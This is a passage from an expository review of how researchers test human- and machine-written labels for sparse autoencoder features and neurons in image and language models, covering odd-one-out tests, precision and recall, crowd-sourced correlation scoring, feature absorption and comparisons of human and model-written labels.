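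Most of the original effect remains after this control. The 2023 study reported 83% accuracy for ResNet-50, which is 23 points higher than participants scored without seeing the true top images. But the control casts doubt on comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 had beaten ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%. After Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline, ViT-B/32 was ahead by about 27 points to 23.

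That reversal depends on the choice of correction. The formula for the covered images, which asks how often participants worked out the answer instead of falling back on the baseline, gives

(0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.58 for ResNet-50

(0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.57 for ViT-B/32

On this measure the two networks are practically equal. The safest conclusion is that the original scores can't rank them.

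Colin and colleagues also designed a task that participants can't solve by elimination. Participants studied an SAE feature's top images, with heatmaps showing where the feature fires, and then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50 and the best possible click scores 100, the typical score ranged from 71 to 86 across six vision transformers. The four that were foundation models, large networks trained for general use, all scored lower than an ordinary classifier of similar size. People can thus often locate a feature in a new image, but the task doesn't test whether they can tell when it is absent, because they know from the start that it is there.

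### Finding the odd text out

Researchers have done much less of this work with language models. In the main study, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) adapted a test in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. Researchers have used related tests for longer on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. According to *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), switching to sparse vectors in 2012 raised the score on one human test of interpretability from 46% to 92%.

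Paulo and Belrose worked with SAE features and short texts. A trial went as follows:

1. The software sorted the texts that activate a feature by strength and divided them into ten equal groups, called activation deciles.
2. It chose one decile at random and drew four texts from it, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked.
3. It added a fifth text that activated other features but not this one, and marked a similar number of its tokens at random.
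4. The rater, who did not know which decile the texts came from, tried to pick out the fifth text.

Human raters identified the odd text correctly 64% of the time across 105 features, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles, compared with 20% for random guessing. An earlier version of the study, by Paulo and Belrose (2025), reported 65% across 56 features, so nearly doubling the number of features made little difference. If raters either recognise the odd text or guess blindly, they would have to recognise it in 55% of trials to score 64%, and in about 73% of trials to score 78%. Raters who could rule out some of the texts before guessing would have needed to recognise it less often.

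Accuracy varied widely between features. Raters scored over 80% on a third of them and under 30% on one in seven. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations, by up to 20 points between the highest decile and the lowest, but stayed above chance in every decile. On the easiest features it stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles. At least for these features, then, even weak activations follow a pattern people can recognise, and a label that ignores them is incomplete.

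This result is hard to compare directly with the less encouraging ones for image networks, because the two experiments test different things. Zimmermann and colleagues always showed people the most strongly activating images and asked about weaker ones. Paulo and Belrose took all four activating texts from the same decile, so raters judging weak activations could compare them with other weak ones. Raters could therefore do well in every decile even if the feature's subject changed between deciles, for example from the Golden Gate Bridge at the top to other bridges in the middle and tourist attractions at the bottom. A label written from the top decile would then be wrong for most of the feature's activations.

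The raters were the researchers themselves. They knew how the test worked, including that the odd text out had randomly marked tokens, so they may have been better than other people at spotting it. The language model, SmolLM2, had only 135 million parameters. Paulo and Belrose also tested features from larger models, but scored those only automatically. Nobody knows whether untrained readers would reach 64%, or whether people would do as well on the features of a large commercial model.

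Two raters judged the same 40 features, and their accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.87 (95% confidence interval about 0.77 to 0.93), so they agreed strongly about which features were easy. However, each feature had only three to five trials, so the individual scores are rough. A rater whose true accuracy on a feature is 64% would score 50% or lower on four trials almost half the time. The correlation also doesn't show that the raters interpreted any feature the same way. One rater could interpret a feature as "bridges" and the other as "San Francisco", and both could pick out a recipe as the odd text.

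### Mixing strong and weak activations

To find out whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength, Paulo and Belrose ran a version of the test in which all five texts activated the feature, four from one decile of activation strength and the odd one from another. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, took this test instead of human raters, on 3,700 features. Its scores on the ordinary test correlated with the human scores at 0.76, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

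If a feature were either on or off and always responded to the same thing, texts from different deciles would look alike, and the judge would pick the odd text correctly about 20% of the time. If it measured the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. The judge should also do equally well whether the odd text activated the feature more or less strongly than the others.

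Neither description fit well. When four texts came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, the model identified the weak text 51% of the time. When four came from a low decile and the fifth from a high decile, it identified the strong text only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be both on-or-off and limited to one meaning.

Weak firings may be a mixed group, which could explain the 13%. If the four weak texts have little in common, the strong one may be the clearest example of the feature's subject, and one of the weak ones will look more out of place. If so, the strong texts share a theme that many of the weak ones lack, as the selection effect would predict. But the test can't distinguish a change of subject from a change of degree. A mildly annoyed sentence would stand out among four furious ones even if "anger" were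 the right label for all five.

### When the marked words give the answer away

A rater can also find the odd text without understanding much about the feature. If four texts have the word "Stark" marked and the fifth has a random word marked, the rater can pick the fifth without reading the sentences. Heap and colleagues found that features of this kind are common even in untrained networks.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this shortcut in a model that predicts protein structures. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which take the place of tokens here. A language model tried to pick the odd one out of five stretches of amino acids and was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A rule that compared only the marked amino acids was right in 36.3%. The language model scored at least 50% on 17 features, and the rule did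 so on 16 of those.

No people took part, and text offers more context than a list of amino acids, so human raters may rely less on the shortcut. But the text version's design doesn't prevent them from using it. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing an odd example with the same marked amino acid as the others. The equivalent for text would be a passage that contains the same word in a context where the feature doesn't fire.

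Such passages would also test precision, which the current version barely tests. For example, one of EleutherAI's features fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A rater who thinks it fires on every "stop" and a rater who has noticed the "don't" will both reject a random text about steel prices. Distinguishing them requires a text such as "the bus stop", which only the first would accept.

### Recognising a feature and naming it

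Asking people to predict a feature's activations tests whether the pattern they see is good enough to sort new inputs. Asking them to rate their understanding doesn't test this, and high ratings don't always go with accurate predictions. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants also described features in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, with an average of 3.68, but they were least accurate at clicking in the right place for those features, and their descriptions of them agreed least.

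In the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people were mostly more accurate on the choices they felt more confident about. Confidence seems more useful for judging which of a person's answers to trust than for judging which network's features people understand.

Prediction tasks leave out the label, however. Paulo and Belrose consider this an advantage, because a feature may be recognisable even if its meaning doesn't fit in a short phrase, and a badly written label can make a clear feature look obscure. But a rater could pick out every text that doesn't belong and still write a label that is far too broad, and anyone who reads a diagram of a model's features sees only the labels.

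Their results suggest that recognising a feature and describing it are related but separate skills. Human accuracy correlated at 0.77 with an automated test of whether a written label identifies the marked words on which a feature fires, but at only 0.48 with a test of whether the label identifies the passages where it fires. A language model wrote and tested those labels, so some of the gap may come from its mistakes.

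Two recent experiments again asked people to predict activations from written labels. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each judged 50 features by reading a machine-written label and choosing which of two texts activated the feature. The wrong text was similar in meaning but had zero activation, so this was a better test of whether a label is too broad. Annotators averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 (87%) with SAEExplainer's labels and 31.67 (63%) with labels from another system, Activation Oracles, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The quality of a label's wording evidently makes a large difference to how well people can predict activations, although the correct text always had a high activation.

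Colin and colleagues collected descriptions from people. Software compared each description with the parts of the top nine images where the feature fired most strongly. The typical similarity was 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong features. Participants had already seen those nine images, so the score measures how well they described them. No one in either experiment was asked to use a human-written label to predict a feature's weaker activations.

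## Testing labels against all of a feature's activations

Researchers can test a label on more than a feature's top examples by collecting inputs that match the label and inputs on which the feature fires, running them all through the network, and counting how often the label is wrong. Language models wrote most of the labels tested this way, usually from strong activations, much as a person would. Labels that people write from top examples are therefore likely to contain similar errors.

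### Three hundred high-scoring labels

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. To score each label, they had GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activations on ten short excerpts, then calculated the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Only about 1,700 labels (0.6%) scored 0.8 or higher. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these labels, picked at random, on new sentences.

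To test whether each neuron fires on text that matches its label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that matched the label and write a sentence around each one. To test whether the neuron also fires on text that doesn't match, they searched a large corpus for text on which it fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text matched the label. They then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and threw out the rest.

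Precision averaged 0.64, so the typical neuron was silent on about a third of the sentences that matched its label. Recall averaged 0.50, so about half of its firings in the test were on something the label didn't describe. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

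Huang and colleagues combined the two measures into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The mean F1 was 0.56. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a label can't score well by being extremely broad or extremely narrow. For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, the label "any text" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.01, so its F1 is about 0.02. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the mean F1 was zero, so GPT-4's labels contained some information about their neurons.

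Both averages come from a test set that the researchers built, in which sentences written to match the label are far more common than in ordinary text. Any activation above zero also counted as a firing, however weak. A higher threshold could improve recall in particular.

Some of the errors may come from the wording of the labels. Huang and colleagues point to the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include all Italian food. Researchers have to decide what a label covers before they can calculate its precision. Human labellers also write ambiguous phrases, but a colleague can ask them what they meant.

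The original scores did not help identify the better labels. Their correlation with F1 across the 300 labels was −0.1, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.21 to 0.01. All 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, and a correlation is usually weaker when one measure covers such a narrow range, so the original scores may still separate good labels from terrible ones. But a researcher choosing among the top 0.6% of labels would have gained nothing by preferring one that scored 0.95 to one that scored 0.82.

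### How a half-wrong label earns a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the test sentences matching the label contain "2001", the label's precision is 0.50.

The original scoring used five excerpts containing the neuron's top activations and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can lower the score only if one of the random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share n of the corpus does, the chance of that is

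1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

Suppose one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001. The scorer then has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the mistake, and otherwise gives the label a perfect score. The scorer would need about 3,000 random excerpts for a 95% chance of seeing "2001" at least once. But five sentences drawn from those that match the label would reveal the mistake 97% of the time.

A person who reads top examples and then glances at some random text is just as unlikely to see the mistake.

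### Swapping a neuron's activation

A neuron could fire on exactly the inputs its label describes without affecting the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues tested for this by running the model on one prompt while replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt, a method called an interchange intervention.

GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Suppose a researcher copies a neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" and inserts it while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron either doesn't carry the year or can't change the answer on its own.

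The researchers ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, locations and other common concepts that account for about 27% of the 300,000 labels. One task was converting miles to kilometres, and another was naming a country's capital. They swapped increasingly large groups of neurons and compared three ways of choosing them: by the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept, by measuring directly which neurons were active on the relevant words, and at random.

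Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random ones on most tasks, and somewhat better on tasks with numbers. Neurons chosen by measuring activations did far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect. The labels would therefore have been little help to someone who wanted to edit what the model knows about capitals.

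These results partly reflect a problem with neurons rather than labels. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and even the groups that did change it contained hundreds of neurons. A label can correctly describe when a neuron fires even if changing that neuron alone has no noticeable effect. The researchers also treated a label as a description of several neurons at once, fitting a weighted sum of the activations of the 16 neurons with the most similar labels. This raised the mean F1 to 0.73, but 16 random neurons fitted in the same way reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from having more weights to fit. SAEs are supposed to provide better units than neurons, so the failure rates for GPT-2 XL neurons may not apply to them.

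### Scoring a label on every image

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a similar test for image networks that uses human judges. In earlier studies, crowd workers usually looked at a neuron's top images and said whether the label fitted them. This measures only recall among the strongest activations, so "animals" passes as easily as "dalmatians" for a neuron that responds to dalmatians.

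Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole collection of images:

correlation = average of (standardised activation × standardised presence)

Presence is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 otherwise. Standardising a number means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation falls if the neuron responds strongly to images without the concept or weakly to images with it. Calculating the correlation requires no threshold for "firing", which is useful for neurons that respond at least slightly to most images.

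The invented label "the word stop" was right on 97.8% of passages, but the correlation is only 0.51 when the feature counts only as on or off.

The calculation requires a person to judge whether the concept is present in each image. Oikarinen and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and paid six cents, including fees, for each batch of 15 judgements. At that rate, judging every image three times would cost $600 for each label tested, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

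Mistakes by the workers are an even bigger problem. The researchers estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, were wrong in about 23% of their judgements. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, as each ImageNet class does. If workers made mistakes at this rate on every image, they would correctly mark about 38 of the 50, but they would also mark about 11,500 images that don't contain the concept. Only about one "yes" in 300 would be right. A neuron that responded to exactly those 50 images would have a true correlation of 1 with the label, but the measured correlation would be about 0.04. Taking the majority vote of three workers would raise it only to about 0.07.

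Real workers probably make more mistakes on borderline images than on obvious ones, so this calculation overstates the effect of their errors. But it shows why researchers can't collect answers for a random set of images and assume the errors will average out.

### Choosing the images and weighing the votes

A random sample also misses rare concepts. If 50 images in 50,000 contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which favours the images that matter most to the calculation:

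1. A cheap image-and-text model called SigLIP estimates how likely each image is to contain the concept.
2. The software uses this estimate and the neuron's known activation to predict how much each image will contribute to the correlation.
3. It draws 80% of the sample in proportion to the predicted contributions and 20% completely at random, so that every image has some chance of selection.
4. It gives each image a weight that cancels out the favouritism. An image that was 100 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts for one hundredth as much.

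Because of the last step, SigLIP's errors make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The method needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. It helped most when SigLIP recognised the concept reliably. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, reported in Oikarinen and colleagues' supplement, it cut the average error for such concepts from 68% of the true correlation to 9%. When SigLIP was little better than chance, the error was about 27% with either method.

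The researchers combine the workers' votes using Bayes' rule, which starts from an initial probability that the concept is present and updates it with each vote. With an error rate of 23%, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and a "no" divides them by the same amount. The table gives the resulting probability for three starting values, assuming that workers make mistakes independently.

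| Initial probability that the concept is present | After three "yes" votes | After two "yes" votes and one "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 66% | 15% |
| 50% | 97% | 77% |

A majority vote would record the concept as present in all six cases. Under Bayes' rule, two votes out of three are weak evidence for a rare concept and fairly good evidence for one that was already likely. The researchers tried a starting probability of 5% for every image, and also tried SigLIP's estimate for each image. Weighing votes this way cut the number needed to about a third.

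Together, the two techniques cut costs by a factor of about 40. The final study used 180 images and three workers per image, and cost $2,160 for 1,000 labels, compared with an estimated $90,000 for random sampling and majority votes. At this budget, the researchers expected an error of 20% to 25% in each correlation. The study didn't include labels written by people, but the method would work equally well on them.

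### Which labels fit the whole range

The study compared five automatic labelling methods on 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. MAIA and DnD use language models to write their labels, while the other three choose a concept from a list. The scores are average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP starting point | ViT-B/16, SigLIP starting point | ResNet-50, 5% starting point | ViT-B/16, 5% starting point |
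|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in every column. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, but here the researchers limited it to one. They think it did best because it was the only method designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. In their view, the methods based on language models did worse partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced labels that were too specific.

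The size of the lead is less certain. The winning version of Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its labels, so using SigLIP's estimates to interpret the votes may have favoured it. With the 5% starting point, it led the other three methods by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant in either network. A separate test partly supports the ranking. The researchers used labels from four of the methods to find neurons that could recognise kinds of image the network had never been trained to classify. Linear Explanations found the best neurons on all three datasets, although it nearly tied with CLIP-Dissect on one.

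All of these correlations are low, partly because workers made errors, but even the best method averaged only 0.24 and 0.30 when SigLIP did all the judging. Many neurons in ResNet-50 respond to several unrelated things, so no single concept could describe them well. One, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. A few neurons in ViT-B/16 had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that labels based on strong activations might work better for SAE features, which are supposed to have fewer meanings.

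The workers often disagreed about whether a concept was present, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. Some labels, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", gave them little information about what to look for. In a smaller test with clearer concepts, kappa was 0.40 for crowd workers and 0.77 for three of the researchers. A research team that judged the images itself could therefore expect much less noise, at least for concepts as clear as these.

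### Features that skip their own subject

When a feature does not fire on text that matches its label, either the label is too broad or the feature responds to its subject only some of the time. Tian and colleagues separated these possibilities by leaving out the label. They gave a language model 15 passages on which an SAE feature fired, including its ten strongest, and had the model write ten similar passages. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new passages on which it fired.

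In early trials, they also showed the language model an automatically written label, and fewer of the new passages made the feature fire. Some labels were too general and led the model away from what the feature responds to. Because the final method uses only the examples, its scores are roughly what a feature would get with a perfect label. A real label that is broader than the examples would have lower precision.

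Most features with high automated interpretability scores also fired on most of the new passages. In an SAE with a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on no more than a fifth. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 may have fired so rarely by chance. A feature that fires on 70% of similar text would fire on five or fewer of ten passages about 15% of the time. It would fire on two or fewer less than once in 500 tries, so chance can't explain most of the 23.

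The true share of patchy features could be higher. The researchers tested only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of their own examples. These requirements removed about four in five features from the million-feature SAE and probably favoured simple ones.

To check whether the generated passages resembled a feature's examples, annotators compared single passages with those examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failures "unrelated". Members of the research team did at least some of the rating, but the annotators weren't accepting everything, since they rejected all 16 passages written for other features.

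The annotators had the examples in front of them and still could hardly tell passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't. A more careful label would not have helped, because they couldn't see any difference to describe. This is a problem for anyone who labels features by reading, and the only way to find such mismatches between a label and its feature is to run new text through the model.

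The gaps are also more common in larger SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid problems that come with size.

### Absorption

One known cause of these gaps is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied, according to Tian and colleagues. It can occur when one concept includes another, as mathematics includes algebra. The feature for the broader concept stops firing on passages about the narrower one, because the narrower concept's feature fires instead.

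The way researchers train SAEs encourages this. Suppose the model represents mathematics as one direction, m, and adds a second direction, a, at right angles to it when the mathematics is algebra. Both have length 1, so a passage about algebra produces m + a. An SAE could rebuild this in either of two ways:

- A "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature each fire with strength 1. The total activation is 2.
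- The "algebra" feature points along m + a and fires alone, with strength √2, or about 1.41. The "mathematics" feature is silent.

Both solutions rebuild the original perfectly, but training penalises total activation, so the second incurs a smaller penalty. It also has no disadvantage on other passages, since the "mathematics" feature can still fire on geometry and calculus, and algebra never appears without mathematics.

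A rater who sees geometry, calculus and statistics in the first feature's examples will naturally label it "mathematics". If a quarter of mathematical passages concern algebra, on which the feature doesn't fire, the label's precision can't exceed 75%, even though every passage that activates the feature is mathematical. To catch the error, the rater would have to notice that algebra was missing from the examples, which is hard with 20 passages.

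Absorption could help explain why sensitivity falls as SAEs grow, because a larger SAE has room for more narrow features that can fire in place of general ones. It may also explain why the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied did not fire on the prefix "al-". Nobody can predict such gaps from the meaning of the label, since algebra is a typical part of mathematics and "al-" is among the most common pieces of written Arabic.

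### Anthropic's checks at weaker activations

Bricken and colleagues had a blinded annotator score features and neurons at various activation levels, with up to 14 points for each interpretation. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, because the annotator usually couldn't suggest what a neuron responded to. The features' advantage over neurons therefore extended beyond the top examples. However, a short label that scores well for one part of the activation range may not fit every other part.

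Templeton and colleagues measured how well labels fit features in Claude 3 Sonnet at different activation strengths. They took four features with straightforward labels, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus rate many of each feature's activations from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the label cleanly identified the text that activated the feature, a 1 meant the connection was vague or was to another part of the passage, and a 0 meant there was no connection.

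Strong activations mostly scored 3, but scores fell as activations weakened. Weak activations were common, and many scored 0 or 1. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to label, so the decline could well be steeper for an ordinary feature.

They suggest that the model might use activation strength to represent its confidence that the concept is present, or how typical the example is. In either case, a person could keep the label and read a weak activation as "possibly the bridge" or "something like the bridge". They also suggest that the SAE might have failed to separate two concepts cleanly, or that the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths. A low score can't be used to distinguish a faint signal of the right concept from a clear signal of a different one, so these explanations need separate tests.

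### How much the weak activations matter

The argument that weak activations hardly affect what a model does is strongest for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Apart from a rescaling step, each feature in that model changes the score of every possible next word in proportion to its activation, so an activation of 10 has ten times the effect of an activation of 1. When they weighted the Arabic feature's activations by strength, most of the total fell on Arabic script. They acknowledge that the argument is less secure for larger models, where later layers process the activations further.

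Templeton and colleagues found some support for the defence in a larger model. Rounding activations below a threshold down to zero made features fit their labels better at the low end and didn't greatly increase the SAE's reconstruction error, so many of the weakest activations may be dispensable. However, a small reconstruction error doesn't always mean a small change in the model's output. A more direct test would remove only the weak activations and measure how much the model's predictions change.

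The effect of an activation also depends on the other activity in the model. Strong activations change the scores of possible next words more, but a weak one can change the probabilities more when no word is already far ahead. Suppose only two words could come next, each with a probability of 50%. A weak activation that adds 0.2 to one word's score raises its probability to 55%. An activation ten times as strong, which adds 2 to the score of a word already at 99.9%, raises its probability by less than 0.1 percentage points.

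Weak activations carry some signal, since the human raters in Paulo and Belrose's experiment beat chance even in the lowest activation decile. Weak activations are also unlikely to explain the low correlations that Oikarinen and colleagues found. An activation close to the neuron's average contributes almost nothing to a correlation, whatever the image shows, so the measure already gives most of the weight to strong responses. However, these were neurons in image networks, which tend to be harder to interpret than SAE features.

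Even if weak activations had no effect, that would only make low recall less worrying when the unexplained firings are weak. Low precision would still be a problem, because a feature that doesn't fire on algebra, or fires on Wednesday but not Thursday, has no activation in the missed cases to dismiss as unimportant.

How much of a feature's activation range a label must cover depends on how the label is used. Someone explaining a single output needs the label to be right at the feature's strength in that case, which may be far below its maximum. If labels came with the range of activations over which someone had checked them, a reader could see whether "Golden Gate Bridge" had been checked at that strength or only at activations five times as strong. Someone using a feature as a detector needs to know what it responds to near the detection threshold and how often it fails to activate when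 the concept is present.

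## Human labels compared with labels written by language models

A language model that labels features doesn't get tired, but it is usually given the same examples a person would see. Researchers who scored human and model labels on the same tests have mostly found small differences, so it is reasonable to let models write most of the labels. Similar scores don't show that the labels are right, though, because people and models tend to make the same mistake when given the same misleading examples.

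### From examples to a score

Automated labelling usually involves two models. An explainer reads examples and writes a label. A scorer then uses the label, without seeing those examples, to predict the feature's activations on other text. Researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

Paulo and colleagues built a pipeline in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels. It read 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active words marked and their strengths listed underneath, and wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. The instructions included sample labels to imitate. The sample for the three idioms mentioned earlier ("over the moon" and two others) is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". A person might have written only "idioms", and three passages are too few to tell whether the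 positive tone matters.

In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation Transluce, gives the example of a label about due dates and deadlines and the text "Submissions are due September 1st", which the study's model splits into eight tokens. The numbers below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

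| | Sub | missions | are | due | September | (space) | 1 | st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The simulation score is the correlation between the two rows, here 0.87. Doubling every prediction would not change the score. Choi and colleagues calculate a single correlation over all the tokens in 25 passages, made up of a neuron's 20 strongest passages and five random ones.

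In detection, the scorer judges whole passages. One of Paulo and colleagues' sample items has a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", and five passages that mention a Patriots tight end, the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end, online videos that can't carry adverts, and an offensive line's tackle and guard. In the sample answer, only the first and last fit the label. Defensive end is also a football position, so a sensible scorer might pick the third passage too and get four of the five judgements right.

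In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked words are the ones the feature fires on. With the same label, it should accept the Patriots passage when "tight end" is marked. It should reject a passage about line coaches when "about" and "men" are marked. It should also reject marks on "defensive" and "to the", because every marked word has to fit.

The same label can score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, since a scorer can easily see that a marked "is" fits. But it scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs turn up in all sorts of passages. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the scorer to predict exactly where in the address the feature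 fires. EleutherAI points out that simulation also gives broad labels high scores too easily. A scorer that marks every "stop" can get a high correlation for a feature that fires only on "don't stop".

Detection scores also come from an artificial mix of text. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that didn't, but most features activate on less than 0.1% of their dataset. If a scorer correctly classifies about 74% of each kind of passage, and the feature activates on one passage in 1,000, the scorer would wrongly pick about 260 of every 1,000 ordinary passages. Only about one in 350 of its picks would activate the feature. A detection score of 0.74 is therefore a poor guide to the label's precision in ordinary text.

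### Scores for human and machine labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI made the first direct comparison in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using neuron labels written by contractors as a baseline for GPT-4's. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than the human ones and that most of GPT-4's scored poorly. The average simulation score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues.

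A year later, Choi and colleagues found the opposite for 100 randomly chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The machine labels averaged 0.61 on simulation and the human labels 0.55, and the machine label scored higher for 75 of the neurons. One expert, an author of the study, wrote the human labels. The researchers had four experts label a few neurons first and chose the one who scored consistently higher. This expert saw the same kind of top examples as the explainer, could check a label's score and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that pace, labelling all 458,752 neurons in the model would take about 14 years of full-time work. The automated system labelled them for less than five cents each.

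The difference of 0.06 is weak evidence that the model understood the neurons better, because the model wrote 25 labels for each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one, while the person wrote about three. Extra attempts can raise the best score a great deal. For one neuron that fires on fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", five machine labels scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. One of these labels picked at random would score 0.25 on average, and the best of three picked at random would average about 0.6.

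The scorer may also have been biased towards the machine's labels. Choi and colleagues had trained the scorer on machine-written labels, so they repeated the test with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the person, and the machine's label now scored higher for 65 neurons. The difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.02), but two labels can score differently even when they show the same understanding of a neuron. For one neuron, both labels named reinforcement learning, a way of training AI with rewards, and listed some typical terms. The machine's label scored 0.83 and the person's 0.74, a larger gap than the one between the averages.

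Paulo and colleagues compared labels for SAE features instead of neurons, using several tests. The table gives median scores. Guessing would score 0.5 on the first two tests and 0 on the third.

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

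People did about as well as the two larger models on fuzzing and detection, and better on simulation. The smallest model did worse. People labelled only 100 features, so differences of 0.01 are not meaningful. The scores on fuzzing and detection may be similar because a competent reader soon extracts whatever the examples contain, so a better writer adds little. It's also possible that the scorer's own mistakes limited the scores, since the same scorer was used for all the labels.

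These explainers date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind the models available in late 2026. Newer models may write labels that score higher than people's, but a model given only top examples still has no examples of a feature's weaker firings to work from.

### Labels from the whole activation range

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples given to the explainer affects its labels. For more than 500 features, they compared labels written from the top examples with labels written from a random sample of all firings, and from a sample drawn equally from each part of the activation range. They scored every label on ten passages from each activation decile and on the 100 passages where the feature did not fire.

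The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for labels from top examples, 0.76 for labels from random samples and 0.77 for labels from evenly spread samples. The corresponding detection scores were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.74. Labels from top examples were better at excluding text on which the feature didn't activate, but they missed more of the weaker activations. If the researchers had scored the labels only on strong activations, as was common at the time, they wouldn't have seen these misses.

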